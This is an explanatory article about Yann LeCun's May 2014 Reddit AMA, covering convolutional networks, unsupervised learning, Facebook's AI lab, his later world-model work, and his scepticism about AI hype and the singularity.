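# Yann LeCun's 2014 "Ask Me Anything" on r/MachineLearning

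## LeCun, Facebook's new lab and the question session of May 2014

On 15 May 2014 the computer scientist Yann LeCun answered written questions from users of r/MachineLearning, a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users call such a session an "Ask Me Anything", or AMA. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. LeCun had taken charge of Facebook's new AI research laboratory a few months earlier. The questions ranged from university courses and programming tools to the future of the field and the dangers it might bring.

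LeCun later shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, and became one of the most prominent sceptics of the claim that AI could destroy humanity. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that he left Meta, formerly Facebook, in late 2025. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history. The AMA records what he expected of AI, and how he spoke of its dangers, at the start of his twelve years at Facebook and Meta.

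### Neural networks and how they learn

Most of the answers concern neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a network for images, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces scores, say one for "car" and one for "plane". The early layers usually respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, as The Conversation explained in the week Facebook announced its lab. The middle layers compute what researchers call a representation, an internal description of the input that the network uses for its task. In older systems, engineers designed that description by hand and trained only the final step, whereas deep learning trains all the layers.

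Training begins with arbitrary weights and an objective function L, a formula that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is the step size. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The computer repeats this for every weight over a very large number of examples.

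The method needs a slope to follow. In an AMA answer that appears in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun compared the bad case to a golf course, where the ground is flat except for one tiny hole and nothing nearby indicates which way to go. His remedy was to make the network much larger than the task requires. Good settings then become numerous and easy to find, though a large network may overfit, meaning it fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. He granted that finding good settings for a small network can, in theory, be as hard as breaking RSA encryption. But he replied that those results concern contrived cases and exact solutions, and that an approximate solution is enough in most applications.

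In supervised learning, people label the training examples with the right answers. LeCun (2018) summarized the procedure on a slide in *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning*: "When the output is wrong, tweak the parameters of the machine". Somebody has to produce the labels, and the system can learn only what they contain, as LeCun pointed out in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for structure in the data itself. One form, which LeCun and others came to call self-supervised learning, hides part of the input and trains the network to predict it from the rest. In a 2018 history of the lab, Facebook gave the example of a machine that watches video clips and learns to predict the next frames. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed. LeCun's example, in an interview with the NYU reporter Ball,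 was a program that chooses stories for a Facebook user's news feed and counts a click on "Like" as the reward.

In the AMA, LeCun named two benchmarks, MNIST and ImageNet, as the test to put to anyone who makes grand claims about AI. A benchmark is a shared collection of examples with known answers, which researchers use to compare methods. They keep some of the examples out of training and report the error rate on those. MNIST is a small collection of handwritten digits and was already quite old by 2014. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and in its best-known contest, systems had to sort pictures into 1,000 classes of object. This was hard for machines at the time, but the blogger daemonmaker (2014), in *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan*, saw "just 1,000 classes" as a sign of how far computer vision still lagged behind people and many other animals.

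### Bell Labs, New York University and a long time out of fashion

LeCun earned an engineering diploma in Paris in 1983 and a doctorate in computer science there in 1987. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, another leading advocate of neural networks. In 1988 he joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. He developed the convolutional network, or ConvNet, there. It is a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image.

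AT&T and NCR deployed a check-reading system based on a ConvNet in 1996. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said that, for a time in the late 1990s, between 10% and 20% of American checks went through one such system. He mentioned the checks to correct what he called a commonly held belief that neural networks had only recently begun to work. The news agency AFP, citing New York University, put the share of checks at about 20%.

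Success with checks did not win over other researchers, and some of the competition came from within Bell Labs. Vladimir Vapnik, Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser, who all worked there, had invented the support vector machine, or SVM. An SVM compares a new input with stored training examples using a similarity function, called a kernel, and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a decision. The mathematics is elegant, and it gave Vapnik a clear way to control how closely the machine fits its training data, which he thought neural networks lacked. LeCun thought this secondary. An SVM with a generic kernel learns no representation of its own, so he argued that it could not cope efficiently with changes in an object's position, orientation or lighting from one picture to the next, whereas a ConvNet could do so quite easily. In the AMA he still called kernel methods "merely glorified template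 matching", a phrase he said had got him into trouble some ten years before. He also said that he liked kernel methods, and that Vapnik and the others were friends.

LeCun became head of image processing research at AT&T Labs in 1996, worked briefly at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and joined New York University (NYU) as a professor in 2003. Neural networks were out of favour for much of this time. According to the AMA answers in FastML, it was very hard to get ConvNet papers into the main computer vision conferences until 2013, and even into NIPS, the leading neural network and machine learning conference, until about 2007. In FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival school of neural network research in Switzerland, similarly describes a "NN winter" when NIPS concentrated on kernel methods and he seldom attended.

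These recollections come from people who turned out to be on the winning side, and LeCun's version shows less grievance than one might expect. He conceded that ConvNets did "OK but not great" on the standard vision benchmarks of the time, which he blamed on small training sets. The reviewers therefore had a reason to be unimpressed by the results on those benchmarks, though he also complained that they paid little attention to record results on other tasks, such as detecting pedestrians.

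Around 2003, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal started what LeCun jokingly called a "conspiracy" to revive the field's interest in learning representations. The effort gained little ground until 2006 or 2007. Much larger datasets then became available, along with graphics processors (GPUs) fast enough to train very large networks on them. In 2012 Hinton's team in Toronto made a large advance in image recognition, and Google soon bought the company the team had set up. Within a year, Facebook wanted its own laboratory.

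### How Facebook got its lab

Facebook already used simple machine learning to rank posts in users' news feeds, and a few of its engineers had been experimenting with ConvNets. In October 2013 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company had formed an AI working group the month before. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) quotes him as saying that the group's purpose was to "help make sense of all the content that people share".

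In the account LeCun gave Ball, Facebook first called him and Bengio to ask how to get into deep learning. When the company asked whether he would join, he said that he was happy at NYU and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. He told Zuckerberg the same by phone. After a visit to California and a second conversation, Facebook accepted his conditions that he stay in New York and keep a part-time post at NYU. The company's New York office, at 770 Broadway, was just up the street from the university.

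He announced the appointment on his Facebook page on 9 December 2013. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes part of the post, in which he gave the lab the "long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and said it was hiring. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Taps NYU's LeCun To Lead AI Lab* (2013), Facebook also agreed to do research with NYU's Center for Data Science, which LeCun had directed since 2012. He stepped down as the center's director but kept teaching and advising his students. His NYU colleague Rob Fergus also joined the lab.

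The timing of the announcement helped with hiring. NIPS was meeting that week, with about 2,000 people, and Zuckerberg attended. The Conversation reported that he held a small reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement and spent the rest of his visit recruiting. This was unusual for the head of one of the world's largest companies at an academic conference, and the article described it as a response to Google's purchase of Hinton's company.

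The lab was called Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. (Meta kept the initials and now expands them as Fundamental AI Research.) Facebook planned offices in New York, London and at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, but the European office eventually opened in Paris, where LeCun saw less competition for talent. FAIR was still small in 2015, when Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* counted about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. Vapnik, the old opponent from Bell Labs, had joined as a consultant in November 2014.

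FAIR published nearly all its research and released much of its code. LeCun explained the policy in The Next Web's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), and his reasons were partly self-interested. He said scientists care about their standing among other scientists, so a lab that forbids them to talk about their work will not get the best ones. Publishing also lets a company influence what others work on. He did not much fear copying, because he thought few competitors could use a technique on Facebook's scale. He gave these reasons six years after the AMA, when the lab was a success, but he was already acting on part of the policy in May 2014. He told the AMA's readers that Facebook would contribute to the public version of Torch, the software that Facebook, NYU and Google's DeepMind all used for research.

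### The AMA and who copied it down

The AMA took place on 15 May 2014, according to FastML. Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), a blog post of 16 May, confirms the date by saying that the session took place "yesterday". The same post reported that Andrew Ng, another well-known deep learning researcher, had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, so Facebook and Google were not the only companies hiring from the small group of such researchers.

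Judging by the questions, many readers were students or working programmers. They asked which research areas suited a beginner, whether a job on a good industrial team required a PhD, and how far to trust techniques based more on experiment than on proof. Others asked for LeCun's opinion of particular companies or of people who warned about AI.

LeCun was one of several prominent guests. Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016) also lists AMAs with Hinton, Bengio and Schmidhuber, and a joint one with Ng and Adam Coates. Hinton's took place in November 2014, and KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* reports that much of it dealt with whether the brain learns as artificial networks do. Schmidhuber began his on 4 March 2015 and was still answering days later. The most popular question for him was why his group did not publish the code for its winning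 competition entries. The Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan also did an AMA, before an interview of 3 October 2014 that daemonmaker thought added little to what he had said on Reddit.

All the quotations from the AMA here come from three readers who copied out parts of LeCun's answers within days or weeks. The longest copy, on the machine learning blog FastML, has "hand-picked" passages sorted by topic, often without the question. *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (Yuret, 2014), published on 18 May for students of the subject, has ten excerpts. The third copy is a comment in an open thread on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members are very interested in the risks of advanced AI. It contains two answers, one about LeCun's hopes and fears for AI and one about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

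Copies of the technical answers can be compared. Six of Yuret's ten excerpts also appear on FastML with the same wording, so there is little reason to doubt that both reproduce what LeCun wrote. Later round-ups need more care. Analytics Vidhya prints career advice as one continuous quotation, but its sentences appear in Yuret and FastML as separate passages in a different order, and at least one seems to come from a remark about physics.

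LeCun's answers on existential risk cannot be compared in this way, because neither machine-learning blog kept any of them. Their wording here comes from the LessWrong comment alone. The bloggers did not necessarily think the subject foolish and may have left the answers out for other reasons, since Yuret was choosing for students and FastML had a great deal of technical material to fit in.

The selections also leave out the votes, most of the questions and any replies to the answers, so they don't show whether forum members cared about existential risk or one person happened to ask, or whether anybody pressed LeCun on his answer. Even the LessWrong commenter, who was looking for this kind of material, missed the answer on existential risk at first and added it in an edit. There may have been other such answers that nobody copied.

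## Convolutional networks and unsupervised learning: the answers and what followed

### One filter, many positions

A ConvNet needs few weights because it uses the same ones all over the image. Take an MNIST digit, which is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels. The filter has 25 weights and one further adjustable number, the bias. The computer places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the 25 pixels by its weight, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and does the sum again with the same 26 numbers:

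y(i, j) = g( b + Σ k(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) )

Here x is the image, k is the filter, b is the bias, and g is a simple nonlinear function applied to the sum. The indices u and v run over the filter's 25 cells. A filter m pixels wide fits into a row of p pixels in p − m + 1 places, here 28 − 5 + 1 = 24. The output is therefore a 24 by 24 map of numbers, which are high where the image contains the filter's pattern, such as a slanted edge.

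In a fully connected layer of the same size, each of the 576 outputs has its own bias and a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels. That makes 576 × 784 + 576 = 452,160 parameters instead of 26. A network with that many parameters can memorize a small training set, and it has to learn to detect the slanted edge separately at each position. A working ConvNet has many filters in each layer and usually shrinks the maps between layers, so small shifts of the digit matter less.

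### Why ConvNets lost for so long, and then won

LeCun blamed the long neglect of ConvNets mainly on small training sets, and in the AMA answers on FastML he dated their breakthrough to the arrival of ImageNet and of very large networks trained on GPUs. The turning point was the ImageNet contest of 2012. A program could name five classes for each photograph, and it made an error if the right class was not among them. The ConvNet built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. LeCun told Mitchell that Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room without explaining what a ConvNet was, although only a handful of people there knew.

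Another of his stories in that interview fits the data explanation less well. He submitted a paper to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, on a ConvNet that labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The training set held only a couple of thousand images, yet by his account the results were as good as any and the system was fifty times faster than the best competing one. All three reviews were very negative. He remembers one reviewer asking why anybody would learn features that an engineer could design by hand. This is an author's memory of a rejection, but it suggests that the habit of designing features by hand held ConvNets back, as well as a shortage of images.

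### Templates, and Vapnik's reply

LeCun's gibe about kernel methods, that they are glorified template matching, is easy to check against the formula for a kernel classifier:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The new image is x, each xᵢ is a stored training example, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. K is the kernel, which the engineer picks in advance. Training sets only the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. A common choice for K is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 when two images agree at every pixel and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The phrase is a fair description of the formula, because the stored examples serve as templates and the machine takes a weighted vote among those that resemble the new image.

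Whether this is a weakness depends on K. If a black vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels high moves one pixel to the right, its black pixels no longer overlap the original ones, so the squared distance between the two images is 40. The squared distance from either image to a blank page is only 20. Under a kernel that compares raw pixels, the stroke is therefore more similar to a blank page than to its shifted copy, whereas in a ConvNet the first map moves one pixel to the right.

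Engineers could fix this by hand. Patrice Simard, also at Bell Labs, devised "tangent distance", a way of comparing shapes that tolerates small shifts and distortions. But with this method a person supplies the knowledge, and LeCun wanted the machine to learn it.

Vapnik's reply, as LeCun reported it to Piatetsky, was about what he called capacity control. With a very small σ, each example resembles only itself, and the machine can fit any training set perfectly. A wider kernel, or a solution in which most of the αᵢ are zero, gives a smoother function, and Vapnik's theorems then bound its errors on new examples. LeCun told the AMA's readers that such bounds, including those for SVMs, were too loose to be of any use, and that sensible people compare models on held-out data. Vapnik had the better theory, but a convolutional network, the kind of model LeCun championed, won the 2012 image-recognition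 contest.

His practical advice began with size: "Make your network bigger and bigger until the accuracy stops increasing." The next steps were to regularize heavily to limit overfitting, then make the network bigger still and pre-train it without labels. The advice has aged well, but size alone was not enough. In very deep networks, the gradients that backpropagation computes tended to vanish or explode as they passed through the layers. The residual network of 2015 added connections that skip a few layers, and LeCun credits it with making networks of dozens or even hundreds of layers trainable.

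### "The future is in unsupervised learning"

LeCun acknowledged in the AMA that the recent successes in images and speech were all purely supervised. In the same answer he wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning". He said people in the field thought it essential for video and language, but few of them believed they had a good method yet. He was interested in unsupervised learning as a way to learn representations, and thought it should be judged by how well a system performs with them.

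His laboratory's preferred method was the sparse auto-encoder. An auto-encoder turns an image x into a code z and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. In slightly simplified form, the version used at NYU minimizes

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ| + β ‖z − f(x)‖²

D is a learned dictionary of small image parts, and z gives the amount of each part to use. The term ‖x − Dz‖² is the error in the rebuilt image, and the sum of |zⱼ| is a penalty on the parts used. Without this penalty, a code with more numbers than the image has pixels could copy the image exactly, and the system would learn nothing. The penalty makes the dictionary fill up with parts that recur in many pictures, such as edges and corners. Finding the best z for each image is slow, so the last term trains a fast encoder f, much like one layer of a ConvNet, to predict it. Training alternates between finding z with the other parameters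 fixed and adjusting those parameters by gradient descent. When one layer is finished, its outputs become the input to the next.

As evidence, LeCun pointed readers to his group's 2013 CVPR paper, released the year before as *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning* (Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2012). The group trained a ConvNet to find people in photographs, both with and without unsupervised pre-training. The training set had 21,845 small images, about half showing a pedestrian and half background, and many were mirrored or slightly distorted copies. The group also varied whether the final classifier received only the second layer's features or the first layer's finer details as well.

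| Features the classifier receives | Labels only | Pre-training, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 23.39% | 17.1% |
| First and second layers | 17.29% | 10.55% |

Each percentage is the average share of large pedestrians missed as the number of false alarms allowed per picture rises from zero to one. Pre-training cut the error by more than a quarter in one design and by nearly two fifths in the other.

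Two older kinds of detector with hand-designed features still did slightly better on this measure, at 9.1% and 9.9%. The ConvNet did badly on the Caltech street scenes, at 71.5% against 46.0% for the best rival trained on the same pictures. Sermanet and colleagues suspected that it relied too much on fine detail, which small figures lack. The experiment showed that pre-training gives a network a better start when labels are scarce, as LeCun said. But the pre-training used the same images as the supervised training, so the experiment could not show what a large amount of unlabelled data would do.

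### Text came first

Layer-by-layer pre-training of this kind soon fell out of use. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton and Bengio had been "obsessed" with unsupervised learning as the way to train deep networks, but that it turned out to be unnecessary. With a different curve g, careful normalization and a few other tricks, backpropagation could train the whole network at once.

Prediction without labels then succeeded on a huge scale in text. Google's BERT learned to fill in words removed from sentences. OpenAI's GPT models predict the next word from the words before it. This approach, used with enormous networks and amounts of text, produced today's large language models (LLMs).

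In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika in the journal Dædalus, LeCun said that he had advocated self-supervised learning for many years but "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP" (natural language processing). He had spent at least ten years on video prediction, hoping that a system able to predict what happens next would have learned that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently, but video proved much harder than text.

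His 2014 answers were more accurate than this suggests. He called language "the next frontier for deep learning" and named it, along with video, as a field that needed unsupervised learning. He was wrong about which field it would succeed in first, and he said he was not particularly interested in language.

He attributes the difference to the number of possible outcomes. An LLM cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every entry in a finite vocabulary. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10 to the power of 24,082 possible versions, too many to list probabilities for. A network that outputs a single prediction instead tends to average the possibilities. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is a picture with a half-faded ball on each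 side.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a representation of the next image and never the image itself. The unpredictable details, such as leaves moving in the wind, can then drop out. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give one of the simplest versions. An encoder turns the current video frame into a list of 192 numbers, z(t). A predictor takes z(t) and an action a(t), such as a movement of a robot arm, and outputs a guess ẑ(t+1). The encoder then processes the frame that really came next, and training reduces

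L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ R(Z)

If training minimized only the squared distance, the encoder could give the same numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the representation would be worthless. Researchers call this collapse. The penalty R prevents it by projecting a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far their distribution along each one departs from a bell curve. Identical representations have no spread, so they incur a large penalty.

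The result is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. To plan, the computer encodes a picture of the goal and tries many random sequences of actions in the model. It keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal and tries similar ones. It then carries out the first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder. In simulated tasks, it did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and reaching with a jointed arm, slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse at the easiest task, navigating between two rooms. The model's prediction error rose sharply when the researchers made an object jump to another place, but a sudden change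 of colour had no significant effect. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that the model can plan only a short way ahead.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the idea to real robots. Meta trained the model on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, with no training data from those laboratories.

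Some of the theory is already in dispute. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, introduced the bell-curve penalty and proved that a round, bell-shaped cloud of representations minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks. It reported tests on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the trained representations do not form such a cloud, and argued that the prediction task works against it. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This repairs the method and does not affect the case for predicting representations.

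Experiments by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give that case some independent support. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, they found that predicting representations held up better than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult.

LeCun went further, though, telling Manyika that cutting video into pieces and predicting it as an LLM predicts words "doesn't work that well". World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, makes that claim harder to defend. Atlas generates the images themselves, up to a minute of video at a time, and the company says they stay consistent in three dimensions. LeCun had once hoped that machines would learn this kind of consistency by predicting video. Generating convincing video is not yet the same as planning a robot's actions, but World Labs also offers Atlas for building robot simulations.

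### AMI Labs and the case against LLMs

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to build world models, and Tech Times put its funding at $1.03 billion. He had complained to Mitchell that LLMs were "sucking the air out of the room". It is unclear what AMI Labs will sell. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes do not know what those companies are working on, and suggested that the companies may be keeping quiet to avoid being copied.

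LeCun argues that LLMs learn by predicting every detail of their input, which works for words but not for data from cameras and other sensors. He also objects that a plain LLM produces one word after another without searching for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Developers correct its answers by training it further on examples, but he argues that these can never cover all the questions people ask.

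He also likes to compare the amount of text used to train a large model with the amount of visual data a young child receives. In the version reported by IT之家's *杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 November, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

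The calculation is correct but proves less than he wants it to, because it counts bytes, and most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People blind from birth also reach human intelligence without any visual input.

Mathematics has been the hardest test of his view. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October, Anthropic announced that a version of its language model Claude had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

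LeCun gave his general answer to successes of this kind in Seoul on 12 October. He said LLMs excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much less predictable. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), which summarizes a Korea Herald report, he supported this by saying that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

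"Predictable" is an odd word for a result that mathematicians had failed to find for eighty years. LeCun gave Manyika a better reason. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can make many attempts and grade them itself, without a person rating each one. He also told Manyika that generating many answers and picking the best is "a very primitive form" of search, and that search should happen among abstract representations, not in language. The 2026 results are strong evidence against this view in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about kitchens and roads, where no program can check in advance whether an action will work.

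When a reader asked what the biggest applications of machine learning would be in the coming decade, LeCun named natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots. Dialogue systems arrived within the decade, built on the LLMs he now criticizes. He said in Seoul that the cars and robots are still not ready.

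## Hype, the singularity and existential risk in LeCun's statements of 2014

### Two tests for hype

LeCun was bluntest in the AMA when readers asked about rival companies. One was Numenta, where the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins wanted to build software on the principles of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Its method was called hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. LeCun replied that Hawkins had "the right intuition and the right philosophy", because future AI systems would be hierarchical and make predictions over time. But he thought Hawkins had greatly underestimated how hard it is to turn these ideas into working programs. As far as he could tell, nobody had shown that HTM came close to the best results on any serious task. In another answer on FastML, he attributed Numenta's publicity to Hawkins's fame.

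He was harsher about Vicarious, a start-up co-founded by Dileep George and Scott Phoenix. In 2013 the company claimed its software could solve 90% of CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, George called CAPTCHAs a "stepping stone" to a general vision algorithm, which he said would amount to general AI. The company released a video but no paper. George said publishing encourages short-term thinking, and Phoenix did not want to give spammers ideas.

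LeCun responded on Google+ with a warning to journalists. A user copied it to the mailing list for Numenta's software, where Jeff Hawkins joined the discussion. LeCun called the claim "a textbook example of AI hype" and said it was easy to succeed on a dataset "you cooked up yourself". He wrote that hype had killed AI about four times in five decades, because people made wild claims to impress investors or funding agencies and then could not deliver. George replied that the test used 10,000 puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a leading CAPTCHA service, and posted a link to them. The link partly answered LeCun's objection, since others could now try the same puzzles.

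In the AMA, LeCun still thought Vicarious was "mostly hype" and said ordinary ConvNets did far better. The paper he cited was probably Google's *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013). Its network transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. The Google team had also assembled its own set of puzzles, so LeCun's complaint about home-made datasets applies to this figure too. But the team described its method in full and also tested it on a public collection of house numbers, where the network read 96.03% of the numbers with every digit correct.

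LeCun advised readers to distrust anyone who claims to have solved artificial general intelligence or to have a system that works "just like the human brain". He jokingly exempted Hinton. He suggested asking such people what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet. He also asked a more theoretical question about HTM: "is this algorithm minimizing an objective function?"

The theoretical question exposes projects that rest on little more than an analogy with the brain. Designers who cannot say what quantity their training reduces have no clear way to tell whether a change to the program improves it. The error rate exposes people who succeed only at a task that nobody else has tried.

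A poor method can pass the first test, because almost any quantity can serve as an objective. LeCun acknowledged this when he said that the real questions are how well a method works and on how many problems. The second test favoured his own approach, since by his account ConvNets had always held the record on MNIST. Both benchmarks consist of still images, whereas HTM was meant for data that change over time. Ian Danforth, writing on the same mailing list as Hawkins, agreed that the software needed results on accepted datasets, but he feared that researchers would meanwhile overlook its ability to learn continuously and remember sequences.

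An error rate also does not measure how many examples a system needed. Vicarious published its method in the journal Science in October 2017. According to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*, the system solved between 57% and 67% of the puzzles from several services, and up to 90% when the company tuned it to one style. It learned from only a few hundred example characters. The paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, also reported better results than deep networks at reading text in photographs, with 300 times greater data efficiency. Vicarious therefore had a real result, though not general AI, and LeCun's question about error rates would not have revealed its data efficiency. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, agreed to buy the business, and George moved to DeepMind with a small team.

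Deep learning was also open to the charge of hype. In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2014) quoted LeCun's warning while attacking newspaper stories about brain-like computers and deep learning. Marcus called deep learning's results on language "feeble so far". In February 2014, LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that researchers with a new technique feel as if they are on a highway to their destination, when they are actually driving in thick fog through a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said researchers had made this mistake with earlier neural networks and with SVMs, and might be making it again with deep learning.

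### Exponentials, sigmoids and infinity

None of the AMA answers preserved in the three copies mentions the singularity by name. LeCun made his argument about it in the same interview with Piatetsky, three months before the AMA. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, traces the basic idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design an even better machine. That machine could then design a better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

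LeCun expected that people would eventually build machines to "rival humans in intelligence", but said, "I don't really believe in the singularity." He argued that progress that feels exponential may follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. A singularity in the strict sense requires faster than exponential growth, because the quantity has to become infinite at a definite moment. LeCun called this an "asymptote", a vertical line that the curve approaches but never reaches.

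Suppose that x measures AI capability, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 1, and that the sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Kind of growth | Rate of change | Value at time t | At time 3 | At time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = x | eᵗ | 20.1 | 22,026 |
| Sigmoid | dx/dt = x(1 − x/1000) | 1000 / (1 + 999e⁻ᵗ) | 19.7 | 957 |
| Infinite in finite time | dx/dt = x² | 1 / (1 − t) | none | none |

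At time 3 the exponential and the sigmoid differ by only 2%, which is easy to miss in real data. By time 10 the exponential is 23 times as high. The sigmoid's extra factor, 1 − x/1000, is what LeCun called a damping or friction term. It is close to 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as x nears the ceiling. On the third curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The value reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 8 at time 0.875, and has no finite value at time 1. LeCun complained that futurists seem to assume there will be no friction, and that they have an incentive to make bold predictions, especially ones they want to come true.

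Human population once followed a curve of the third kind. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 historical estimates. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by their formula, a population that was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 would double every five years by 2016 and become infinite on 13 November 2026. The formula worked until the 1990s, when growth fell behind it. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to act first. The slowdown is a good example of LeCun's friction, though it took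 more than thirty years to appear.

The weakness of the sigmoid argument is that it does not locate the ceiling. If the ceiling in the table were a million instead of 1,000, the value at time 3 would rise only from 19.7 to 20.1, so it is hard to tell a low ceiling from a very high one using early data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay, argues that anyone who expects AI to level off before it becomes dangerous must either provide a model of why or accept a default rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In one of the essay's examples, as summarized by Random Chaos, researchers fitted a sigmoid to data on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the next model soon passed the predicted ceiling. The default rule is also rough, and the essay itself questions what the statistical distribution behind the rule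 would mean for AI.

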